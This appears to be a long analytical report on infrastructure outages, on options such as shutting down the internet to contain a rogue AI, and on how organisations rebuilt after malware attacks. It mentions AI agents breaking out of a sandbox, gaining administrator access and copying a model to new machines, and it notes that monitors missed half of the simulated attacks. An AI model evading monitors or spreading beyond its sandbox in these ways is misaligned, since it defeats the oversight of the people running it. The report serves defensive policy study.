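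Rogers had been upgrading the core of its network. A configuration error flooded the core routers with data and crashed them, as BIV's *CRTC posts independent report on Rogers outage* explains. Recovery was slow partly because engineers managed the network through that same core, so the failure cut many of them off from the equipment they had to repair.

The error disabled both Rogers mobile phones and Rogers landlines, so neither could serve as a backup for the other. Rogers later told the regulator that it was spending at least 250 million Canadian dollars to physically separate its wireless and internet networks. In 2024, the regulator accepted that the company's measures had dealt with the cause. It is reassuring that a national network came back in 26 hours, but the outage also shows how far one mistake can spread when services that people use as substitutes for each other share equipment.

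### Software that many services share

Hospitals, airlines and banks buy much of their software from the same few companies. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but crashed computers couldn't download the correction. Technicians often had to restart each machine in a special mode and delete a file by hand. If that took 15 minutes per machine, the repairs would have taken more than two million hours. Thousands of organisations shared the work, and six days after the update CrowdStrike said that over 97% of the affected Windows systems were back online.

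On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, whose network helps to deliver about a fifth of all websites, took part of the internet offline. Windows Report's *Microsoft Investigating Issue Blocking File Actions in Copilot for 365 Users* (2025) notes that Cloudflare's chief executive confirmed it wasn't a cyberattack, although the company's engineers had suspected one at first. A database change had doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's machines read, and their software failed when the file exceeded its limit. The engineers restored an older version of the file, and most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the trouble began. The repair was much faster than CrowdStrike's because they could make it centrally.

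Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 was slower to fix, even though Microsoft owned all the affected servers. For 23 hours and 50 minutes, most affected users couldn't open their mailboxes in Exchange Online, its email service. The cause was a defect in a fix that Microsoft had installed in July on its gateway servers, which direct users' traffic. The defect appeared only under heavy load, and ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft's tests missed it because they used older machines with fewer processor cores. On 12 November, about 14% of the servers were offline for another reason, and traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved onto the servers that carried email. As servers froze, their work passed to others, which then froze too. More than 80% were unresponsive within two hours.

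Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the fix, restart it again and return it to use, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Some restarted servers froze again under the waiting traffic, so engineers had to restore the service gradually. Microsoft also doubled the time its systems would keep trying to deliver a delayed message, from 24 hours to 48. Under the old limit, the outage would have come within ten minutes of when the first delayed messages began to expire. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages.

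The Microsoft email outage affected hundreds of hospitals, doctors' practices and community services in Britain's National Health Service. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that some hospitals cancelled operations, some staff used paper records, and the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including for cancer. Emergency treatment could continue because patients and doctors were in the same building, but a referral has to get from one building to another, and someone has to notice if it doesn't arrive. Delayed referrals can cause harm that nobody sees until weeks later.

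### Payments

A fault at one bank can delay payments for customers of other banks. On 16 November 2026 a software bug disrupted transaction processing at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank. An FBI official traced the problem to software the bank had released that morning, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. Customers of other banks noticed delays when they sent money to Chase customers or received it from them, although their own banks were working. International Business Times' *US Bank Outages* reports that Chase was posting transactions normally by about 6:30 that evening.

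During the CrowdStrike outage, the affected Chase branches stayed open and tellers handled customers' transactions by hand, according to Zonebourse's *JPMorgan déclare que la majorité des distributeurs automatiques de billets fonctionnent normalement*. This works for someone who needs cash that day, but Chase has only about 4,800 branches, which couldn't process by hand all the payments its customers normally make by card and telephone. Shops could accept cash, or take some card payments offline and collect the money later, at the risk that a customer's account was empty.

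### Air travel

On 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, halted departures nationwide after an attempt by a contractor, L3Harris, to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, disrupted its network. A first attempt, on 21 October, had failed. According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), FAA chief Bryan Bedford told Congress that on the second attempt the technician forced the change through without knowing that the fibre-optic line had a fault. A flood of signals on a backup copper line then spread through the network. L3Harris instead emphasises an incompatibility between two types of router. KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says* reported that the FAA had not independently confirmed this.

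The equipment was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and radio and radar became unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 main control centres. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the repair, which was a small example of selective disconnection. L3Harris blocked the El Dorado site and another in Amarillo, Texas, and technicians turned off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., nearly five hours after the trouble began.

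About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the halt began, and controllers brought them down safely with the radio and radar that still worked, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The fallback therefore protected the people already flying but kept almost everyone else on the ground. Over the next days, airlines struggled to catch up. Let u be the share of normal demand that a service can still meet during an outage of length t, and s its spare capacity afterwards, also as a share of normal demand. The time it needs to clear the backlog is

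recovery time = (1 − u) × t / s

If no flights leave for 4.75 hours and airlines have 10% spare capacity, they need about 48 hours to clear the backlog. In practice, airlines cancelled many flights instead of postponing them. More than 18,100 flights due to leave between 13 and 15 November were cancelled or at least three hours late, though some would have been anyway.

Three days after the FAA's failure, a failure at United Airlines delayed hundreds of flights and led to 28 cancellations. Aircraft and crews were ready, but United couldn't give pilots the final weight of each aircraft, which they need for their calculations before take-off. Flights already in the air continued as normal. United fixed the problem within about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *United Airlines says technology outage that delayed departures has been resolved*, though other accounts say it took more than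 90 minutes. United had not said publicly which system had failed or why. In August 2025, a failure in its flight-information system, which supplies data for weight and balance calculations, had delayed more than 1,000 flights.

Aviation has backups for most of its systems, but a single fault can disable a system and its backup together. In January 2023 one damaged file corrupted the main system for pilots' safety notices and its backup, and the FAA stopped all domestic departures. Moneycontrol's *FAA links computer outage to procedural error* reports that Canada's notice system also failed that day, but flights there continued because staff could share the notices by fax, telephone and radio. In September 2025 two cut cables disabled the primary and secondary data routes to air traffic control in Dallas. According to an American Airlines letter described in CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure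 is to blame for hours long ground stop*, the FAA found another way to release flights, but it was extremely slow.

Backup links are much less reliable when they can fail together with the main link. If two links are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time. If one failure in ten takes out both, they are down together about 0.1% of the time, roughly ten times as much. Canada's fax machines were a good backup because they didn't depend on the damaged system.

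### Superintelligence as an explanation

The failures at Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and United happened within five days, and Apple and the National Security Agency had outages the day after the last of them. On 16 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated on television the superintelligence theory, according to which programs able to write and repair their own code might be setting off changes that older systems couldn't keep up with. He also said that CISA considered the incidents unrelated, and Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) notes that he offered no technical evidence for the theory.

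T.J. Marlin, who heads Guardrail Technologies, also doubted that the failures were a coincidence. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) that so many by chance were "statistically improbable" and pointed to a shared supplier, update or dependency. How improbable they were depends on which failures one counts. If failures are independent and an average of one a week is big enough to make national news, the probability of six or more in a given week is about 0.06%, or about 3% for at least one such week in a year. If the average is 2.5 a week, the probability is about 4%, so one would expect two such weeks a year. After the first few failures, reporters also covered smaller ones. On 17 November they noticed that the National Weather Service's website had been down for about an hour, which would hardly have been news a month earlier.

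The known causes, none of which required an AI, also have different histories. Microsoft's defect dated from July, the FAA's contractor had first tried to install the router in October, and Chase released its software on the morning of its outage.

AI may still have contributed indirectly to some failures. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the National Security Agency's outage to repairs for one of the PHP flaws that researchers had found with AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026). He said that organisations were upgrading many systems and that not all of them came back as expected. This explanation is much more plausible than Mullin's theory. It also means that defenders can cause outages by repairing flaws quickly, so a faster clean-up of an AI worm could also disrupt services.

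### What accidents can't show about an attack

Marcus Rogers, who directs a computer forensics laboratory at Purdue University, told the Los Angeles Times that if small human errors can cause such failures, a deliberate attack could presumably cause them more easily. This is a reasonable inference about starting a failure, but less so about how large the failure would be. CrowdStrike's update reached millions of computers at once because their owners had allowed the company to install software on them. An attacker would first have to get control of such a channel, as intruders have sometimes done.

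Recovery from an accident is probably a poor guide to recovery from an attack, because in an accident nobody undoes the engineers' work. The flood stopped when L3Harris blocked two sites, but an intruder could have started another from a third. The attackers who cut power in Ukraine spent about six months studying their targets and then struck the three companies within 30 minutes of each other, according to Hunton's *NERC report highlights lessons learned from Ukraine electric utility cyber attack*. They also damaged the devices they knew the engineers would need for the repair. Even so, they kept the power off for no more than about six hours. These human attackers may have wanted only to make a point, so this doesn't show how long a determined AI could have kept going.

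Repeated outages would strain a service more than any single outage described here, because it can keep up only if it clears one backlog before the next begins. By the formula above, a hospital that can do 60% of its normal work on paper and has 10% spare capacity afterwards would need four days to recover from a one-day outage. It could keep up if an attacker caused a one-day outage once a week, but if the outages came every three days, its waiting list would grow indefinitely, even though its computers would be working two-thirds of the time.

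Accidents also tend to disrupt one service at a time. In November 2026, the FAA could still telephone its contractor, hospitals had electricity, and people whose bank was slow could use another card. Nobody has seen how a modern country copes when power, telephones and payments all fail for a week because an attacker keeps interfering. There is some evidence about living without connections from deliberate national internet shutdowns, and about repair from companies that have rebuilt after destructive malware, but the electricity stayed on in most of those cases.

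### Whether manual fallback is disappearing

The Ukrainian companies recovered within hours because staff could still close breakers by hand. A company loses that option if it replaces such equipment with devices that work only through software, or dismisses the people who know how to use the old controls. Telephones are losing a similar fallback. A traditional landline gets its power from the exchange over the copper wire, so it can work during a power cut. The fibre connections that replace it need electricity in the home, so they fail unless the household has a battery.

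Older equipment isn't always a better fallback. Bedford told Congress that FAA facilities still use paper slips and floppy disks, and that staff sometimes have to 3D-print parts for obsolete machines. The flood of signals on 13 November began on the old copper backup line. Bedford argues that modern systems could prevent such outages, and he may be right, but he was also asking Congress for billions of dollars to buy them. A modern system can keep a manual mode if the buyer asks for one, but it costs extra and nobody uses it in most years.

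Staff matter at least as much as equipment. A hospital may have paper forms, but nurses who have worked only with electronic records will be slow to use them at first. The November failures also led people to ask whether companies and the American government had cut technical staff too quickly. So far, most of the evidence for a general loss of manual skills is examples like these, and governments rarely publish figures on how many substations or pumping stations their utilities could run by hand at the same time. A utility could find out by switching off its remote controls for a weekend and counting the sites its crews keep running.

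## Whether the internet could be shut down, and what that would cost

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately owned networks whose operators have agreed to carry each other's traffic, so no single switch can turn it off. A government can give orders only to the operators within its reach. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at RAND, asks whether the United States could shut down the internet if a rogue AI had spread around the world. Vermeer also considers two other drastic measures: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, and specialised AI programs that would fight the rogue one.

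He deliberately considers the hardest case, in which the AI is already worldwide or soon will be, threatens humanity and the survival of the US government, and might be able to keep running without human maintenance. He considers only measures that could work globally and that the United States could take quickly and alone. This excludes smaller steps, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. His conclusions are about last resorts, so they aren't evidence against more limited disconnections.

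### Why a network that survives damage resists a shutdown

Every network on the internet uses the border gateway protocol (BGP) to share which addresses it can reach with neighbouring networks, which pass the information on. When a cable breaks, the routers at either end withdraw the routes that used it, and other networks switch to the next best route without approval from a central computer. Routers respond the same way whether a ship's anchor cut the cable or a government ordered it cut.

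Suppose that k separate routes connect two networks, and that a shutdown closes each route independently with probability q. Then

P(the two networks lose contact) = qᵏ

If officials have a 90% chance of closing each of 20 routes, and each closure is independent of the others, the probability of closing all 20 is only about 12%. In practice, many routes run through the same buildings and cables, so one action can close several. Any routes left open may also be very slow.

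Slow links would hinder some kinds of AI much more than others. At one megabit per second, 200 gigabytes of model weights would take more than 18 days to transfer, while the 50-kilobyte files that define an OpenClaw agent would take less than half a second. A partial shutdown could therefore keep a large model from copying itself but still let its existing copies send each other short commands.

### Routing, names and cables

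The most sweeping method would use BGP. Tier 1 networks, the backbone companies that most smaller networks depend on, can reach the whole internet through free agreements with one another. If they all withdrew their routes at about the same time, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. But nobody publishes a list of these companies, and Vermeer thinks most of them are outside the United States. If the US government could force the American ones to comply, it might cut the country off from the rest of the world but not shut down the internet elsewhere. Monitoring systems would also detect such a large disturbance and might automatically reverse it.

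BGPSec, a more secure version of BGP, uses digital certificates to confirm that routes are genuine. Officials could revoke the backbone companies' certificates, and networks that check them would then reject those companies' routes, but few networks currently check them. In a 2022 survey of operators who had joined a routing-security scheme, only 15% had reviewed or tested an early version of BGPSec.

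The second target is the domain name system (DNS), which turns a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, which have copies in nearly 2,000 places. Nine of the organisations are headquartered in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers DNS the easier target. If the root servers were shut down, most lookups would take about a day to fail because many other servers keep copies of recent answers.

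An AI could get around a DNS shutdown by storing numerical addresses beforehand and using them directly, while email and websites would stop working for most of the people trying to stop it. A shutdown would work best against simpler programs that have to look up a name to find their controller, but authorities can already stop many of those by seizing the particular domain, as they did with the botnets in March 2026.

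Officials could also cut physical connections. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of traffic between continents, and networks exchange much of their traffic in buildings called internet exchange points. There are more than 600 active or planned cables and over 1,000 exchanges, but traffic is very unevenly distributed among them. According to one estimate, 50–70% of internet traffic in 2016 passed through a group of data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic.

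Nevertheless, he thinks a complete physical shutdown could not be done quickly enough to be useful. It would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world. Even then, satellites, smaller exchanges and the private links between large technology companies would carry some traffic. Blowing up exchanges would be quicker than unplugging cables, but there are probably too many to destroy without other governments' help.

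He thinks attacks on the internet's routing or domain name systems might work, at least temporarily, if the AI needed those systems to communicate. But a very capable AI might build new routes through machines it controlled. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without the internet to coordinate their work.

### Nuclear explosions in space

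A nuclear warhead detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which drives sudden voltages through wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. At its strongest the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, so a wire one centimetre long would receive

50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V

An electromagnetic pulse can ruin many small electronic components. Longer wires pick up more of its energy, so power lines are especially vulnerable. But a building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and the construction of large computing facilities often shields them well. The pulse might therefore do less harm to an AI in a data centre than to the power grid that supplies nearby homes. If the grid failed, though, the AI would also lose power once its backup supplies ran out.

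Vermeer estimates that each explosion would expose only about 100,000 square kilometres to at least three-quarters of the pulse's maximum strength. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The attackers would also have to wait between explosions for the atmosphere to recover, and nobody knows for how long.

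Nobody can test how much equipment a real pulse would destroy without setting one off. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back. People would also have to be sure the attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt their own ability to respond. If the AI had working backups, a country without power or telephones would be much less able to fight it. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, since whenever the targets are known, cutting their power would do less damage.

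### Sending an AI after an AI

The third measure has two versions. "Digital vermin", an idea from Vermeer's RAND colleague Edward Geist, would spread across computers and use up their processing time with pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. A hunter/killer AI would instead find and delete copies of the rogue AI. Both would have to break into machines and stay there while the rogue AI tried to remove them.

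Vermeer shares Gruetzemacher's worry that a hunter/killer would need as much freedom as its target. But Vermeer thinks the hunter would have a large advantage, because the rogue AI has to steal computing power from scattered devices, whereas a government could give its own AI entire data centres. That advantage would be enormous against a botnet of TV boxes like Kimwolf, but much smaller against an AI that had taken over data centres.

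A crude version of this idea was tried in August 2003, when somebody released Welchia, a worm that deleted another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia produced so much traffic that it disrupted some of the networks it was meant to help.

Vermeer considers a specialised hunter/killer AI more likely to work than the other two measures, though still highly speculative. He suggests using it first, then restricting the internet to stop any surviving copies of the rogue AI from spreading, and keeping the nuclear pulse as a last resort. This order makes sense because the specialised AI needs the network to reach its targets. He doubts that even the combination would be enough, and concludes that governments should agree on coordinated local and national responses in advance and, above all, prevent such a crisis.

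### Networks that have been cut off before

When the Morris worm spread in November 1988, many universities and laboratories disconnected from the internet, which then had only about 60,000 computers. The US military also cut the links between its network and the research network. Disconnecting kept the worm out of some places, and most sites were clean within a few days. But programmers were distributing the repairs by email, which disconnected sites couldn't receive. One early message explaining how to stop the worm took more than a day to reach many of its readers.

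Whole countries have gone offline too. On the night of 27 January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to shut down. They withdrew about 3,500 BGP routes, most of them within half an hour, and most of the country stayed offline until 2 February. One provider, which served the stock exchange, kept working for several more days. Some Egyptians got online by using dial-up modems to call foreign providers.

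Iran took about a day to disconnect most of its users in November 2019. It kept them off the global internet for about a week, while banks and some other services continued on a domestic network. Afghanistan's Taliban government cut internet and mobile services nationwide for about two days at the end of September 2025, disrupting flights and banking. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, though many affected only one region or one type of connection.

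These cases show that a government can disconnect a country within a day if a few providers control its outside links and obey orders. This would be harder in the United States, which has far more providers and links. A shutdown meant to stop protesters from organising can work even if a few people get around it, but one meant to contain an AI could fail if 5% of the country's connections survive, because the AI may need only one of them.

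### What a shutdown would cost

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that Egypt's five-day shutdown cost at least $90 million, or $18 million a day. At that rate, a year-long shutdown would cost about 3–4% of the country's annual economic output. Only about a quarter of Egyptians used the internet at the time, and the estimate covers mainly lost telecommunications revenue, so a shutdown of the same length would cost a modern economy a larger share of its output.

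In 2016 the consultancy Deloitte estimated that a temporary internet shutdown would cost a highly connected country $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. For the United States this comes to about $800 million a day. The figure is probably too low for 2026, because card payments, hospitals and supply chains now depend more on remote computers.

There is no comparable evidence for the whole world. World output is about $275 billion a day, so if a global shutdown reduced it by a share f,

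cost per day = f × $275 billion

The shutdown would cost $11 billion a day at 4% and about $82 billion a day at 30%. A botnet that did $500 billion of damage, which is within the range Amodei described, would do as much harm as 45 days of shutdown at the lower rate or six days at the higher. These figures leave out deaths, which could matter more than the money if the shutdown lasted longer than hospitals and water companies could manage without the internet.

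The comparison also overstates the benefit of a shutdown, because it assumes that turning off the internet would prevent all of the AI's damage. If it prevented only half, the break-even times would be half as long. A global shutdown could be worth the cost to stop an AI about to kill millions of people, but hardly to stop slow worms on TV boxes.

### Deciding what to disconnect

Officials would probably have to act before they knew what they were fighting. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise they ran four times that year. Participants, including current and former US officials, played the president's senior national security advisers. They first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones and essential services that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, they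 found out that AI agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

In the first part, the participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter China from further moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China to lock down networks as fast as possible. Smith and colleagues report that participants considered these responses mutually exclusive, since a country can't easily prepare to fight China while asking it to share control of its networks.

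The participants still found several steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that might be infected, strengthening the defences of essential services, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But these measures are fairly local, and disconnecting the internet worldwide would require cooperation with governments that officials might suspect of the attack.

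The participants also wanted to switch off the most dangerous systems without switching off everything, but didn't know how. They had no list of the connected machines or of the services that most needed to be unplugged, and they didn't know how unplugging them would affect the public. Some suggested physical shutdown switches, because an AI that had taken over a machine could ignore a command sent through software. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephone network they would need to coordinate the shutdown.

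An exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, and the second part of this one assumed the AI's worldwide spread. But attribution is a real problem. In July 2026, OpenAI took four days to connect Hugging Face's announcement with its own agents. Both companies could investigate and neither was trying to hide from the other, whereas a hostile government would have no reason to help.

### What company kill switches can reach

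AI companies can stop their own models much more easily than anyone can stop the internet. Large models run on many machines at once, so companies don't stop them with a single button. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes OpenAI's new procedure, in which a monitoring AI reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when it detects something dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The company hopes to make shutdowns for severe problems fully automatic.

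Thirty minutes would be fast enough for most of the events of 2026, since the agents at Hugging Face needed hours to get administrator access and Palisade's took most of an hour to install a model on a new machine. But the thirty minutes begin only when the monitoring system detects something. Anthropic tested its monitoring by running 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The system missed half of them every time and reliably caught only eight. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

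Other switches cut off things an agent needs, such as its login credentials. A product from the software company Salesforce can block these, and can also halt a single agent or a whole company's account. Blocking the credentials would lock a rogue agent out of the systems that recognise them, but it wouldn't affect an agent that had stolen others.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. This is the only proposal that might stop a stolen model running on someone else's hardware, because a chip would stop working when its licence expired, wherever it was. Axios notes that versions of this technology exist but would need much better protection against tampering, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to use it. Chips already sold without the feature would keep working,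 as would the ordinary processors in gaming computers and TV boxes.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

No American law guarantees that AI companies can shut down their models, as a supporter of new legislation points out in a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require certain companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely.

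It would apply to a model trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power if the company offers the model to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have 15 days to report a serious incident, such as the model interfering with its own shutdown, gaining unauthorised access to its weights, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour.

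After such an incident, the Homeland Security Secretary could order the company to respond in proportion to the danger, from slowing the model down to shutting it off. An appeal wouldn't suspend the order, and defying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says that officials would get no direct access to the company's servers. The company would have to carry out the shutdown itself, and officials would check afterwards that it had done so.

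This would partly fill the gap that Colgan and colleagues found, in which officials would have had to go through the courts if a company refused to cooperate. But the bill might not cover the attack on Hugging Face that inspired it. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began in a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Whether the exclusion applies is debatable. The bill defines red-teaming, one kind of excluded testing, as taking place in a "controlled environment", and agents that have broken out of their sandbox are arguably no longer in one. The bill does not define the other excluded category, "other structured testing".

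Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that the government could use the bill to solve an emergency quickly. This is his stronger objection, because an order can stop a model only if someone notices the problem while the company still controls it. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might do only what the law requires instead of competing to be safer. That objection applies to most safety rules, and the bill would not prevent a company from doing more.

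Neither the company's switch nor the Secretary's order can stop a copy that is already running elsewhere, because the company doesn't control that machine and the order binds only the company. Neither a criminal with a rack of gaming computers nor the owner of a hijacked TV box would be a covered company under the bill.

On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also supports requiring kill switches and hoped for action on AI in the session's last weeks. If the bill doesn't pass in time, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities, under a Republican president. The law firm Crowell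 & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees interest from both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Which disconnections would work

The smaller disconnections are practicable because someone already controls the equipment. The table compares them with the larger ones.

| Measure | Could people do it now? | What it could stop | What it would miss |
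|---|---|---|---|
| A company halts its own model | Yes, once it notices a problem | Agents whose weights are still on the company's machines | Copies elsewhere, and programs or keys the agents left behind |
| An operator isolates servers or a data centre | Yes | Copies on those machines | Copies that had already moved |
| Internet providers quarantine homes | Yes, for infections they can identify | Slow worms on household devices | Devices nobody has identified |
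| Authorities seize domains and control servers | Yes, with preparation and foreign help | Botnets that depend on a few servers | An AI with no central point |
| A government cuts its country's outside links | Yes, where a few providers control them | Most large transfers across the border | Copies already inside, and satellite links |
| Governments shut down the global internet | Probably not | Most large transfers between continents | Surviving copies, local networks and short messages |

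Disconnecting a country from the global internet makes the most sense early, while the AI is still on only one side of the border. It could give the country time to fix the security flaws the AI uses, provided the patches had already arrived or could arrive another way. Once copies of the AI are on both sides, disconnection mainly stops them from working together across the border, and it also hinders cooperation between the people searching for them.

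The measures people can carry out depend on knowing where the AI is. A global shutdown is the only measure in the table that doesn't, and it would be most tempting after every search had failed. But it would leave copies of the AI running on their machines, and people would still have to find them.

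## How organisations have rebuilt after losing their networks

After people cut off infected machines, they have to restore working systems without letting the intruder back in. Nobody has had to do this after an AI fully escaped. But ordinary malware has several times disabled most of a large organisation's computers, and records of those recoveries show what rebuilding takes.

### Maersk, 2017

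NotPetya was a worm that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine on 27 June 2017 through an update to accounting software. It posed as ransomware, but victims couldn't recover their files by paying. It spread far beyond Ukraine, and Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) puts the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

Maersk, a Danish company that runs one of the world's largest container shipping lines, lost its Windows computers and the telephones that ran over its network. Its mainframes, Linux machines and storage network were not infected, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025). The Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017) describes how staff improvised with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes to get goods from ships to shore. CIO Dive reports that Maersk's chairman,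 Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company worked essentially without IT and that its volume fell by only 20%.

Maersk had backups of almost all its individual servers, three to seven days old, and the index to them was on an infected machine. But nobody could find a backup of the domain controllers, the servers that decide which users may log in to which systems. *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018), which quotes a Wired investigation, explains that Maersk had about 150 domain controllers that copied their data to one another. This protected the company if one failed, but the worm attacked them all at once.

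One copy survived because a power cut had taken an office in West Africa offline. Andy Powell, then Maersk's security chief, said it was in Lagos, Nigeria, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*, and his predecessor Adam Banks agrees. Wired places it in Ghana. The accounts also differ on whether the hard drive travelled by scheduled flight or company jet. According to Wired, it had to be carried because sending several hundred gigabytes over the office's slow connection would have taken days.

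Snabe said that Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. He thought this would normally take at least six months. Business took longer to return to normal. Maersk's results for the third quarter of 2017, reprinted in CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller*, put the cost at $250–300 million, mostly from July and August.

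The speed of Maersk's recovery depended on borrowed labour. The company had a team of 2,000 and got 10,000 more people from Deloitte and IBM. If an attack hit 50 companies of Maersk's size at once, they would need to borrow 500,000 people, far more than firms like Deloitte and IBM could lend at short notice.

### Ireland's health service, 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides Ireland's public healthcare, had more than 70,000 devices at about 4,000 locations. On 18 March 2021 an employee opened an infected spreadsheet sent by email. The intruders had access for eight weeks before launching the Conti ransomware in the early hours of 14 May. HSE managers said it encrypted 80% of their computer systems, according to the official review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021).

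The HSE switched off all its systems that morning and disconnected the national health network from the internet. This shut the attackers out, but hospitals that the ransomware hadn't reached also lost access to shared systems. Staff lost email and networked telephones, so they used mobile phones, fax machines and paper. Hospitals could still take X-rays but couldn't look up a patient's earlier ones. Five centres stopped radiotherapy, and the HSE arranged for urgent patients to go to private hospitals, according to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General. PwC found that the services best able to carry on were arguably those that still relied on paper records.

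The ransomware had also encrypted some of the online backups, and the HSE copied data to offline tape only occasionally. The HSE refused to pay the ransom of almost $20 million. Technicians had begun restoring from the backups they had when the attackers posted a free decryption program on 20 May. The HSE's security contractor tested the program and wrote a more stable version. PwC thinks that without the attackers' program the HSE would very probably have lost a lot of data and taken considerably longer to recover.

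The HSE restored its main system for checking users' identities within days. It had decrypted 47% of its servers after one month, 94% after two and all of them after three. By 21 September, 130 days after the attack, it had restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. Staff then had to type in the records they had kept on paper, and some data was permanently lost.

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) spent €51 million in 2021 responding to that year's ransomware attack. That figure excludes the costs of independently run hospitals and much of the staff time. The HSE also expected to spend almost €657 million over seven years on better security, mainly to make up for years of neglect.

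### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover discovered a cyberattack on 31 August 2025 and shut down its systems. A modern car factory can't easily build cars without computers, and production stopped for more than five weeks. By late September the company had restored some of its systems for paying suppliers, distributing spare parts and registering cars. It restarted production in stages from 8 October, beginning with engines and batteries, and reached normal levels around the middle of November. It has said little publicly about which clean copies it used to rebuild.

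The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit, estimated that the attack cost the country's economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Many were suppliers whose own computers worked but who had nobody to sell parts to. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help the company support its suppliers.

### Steps of a trusted rebuild

Engineers first isolate the damaged systems, because anything they repair on an infected network may be reinfected. The HSE had to switch everything off because its network had few internal barriers. With more barriers, it could have disconnected some hospitals and left others working. One hospital brought in an outside company to confirm that its systems were clean, which let it resume urgent radiotherapy within a week.

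Engineers then look for clean copies of programs and data. Maersk and the HSE both found that having backups did not guarantee they could rebuild. Engineers also need to know where each copy is, how old it is and which other systems it depends on.

Next they restore the systems that control who may log in. In Ireland the attackers had taken over at least 33 accounts with administrator powers. If the HSE had restored its servers without securing those accounts, the attackers could have used them to take over the servers again. Beaumont Hospital in Dublin noticed the intruders two days before the ransomware struck. It changed the passwords of 4,500 accounts and tightened its firewall, which helped it avoid widespread encryption.

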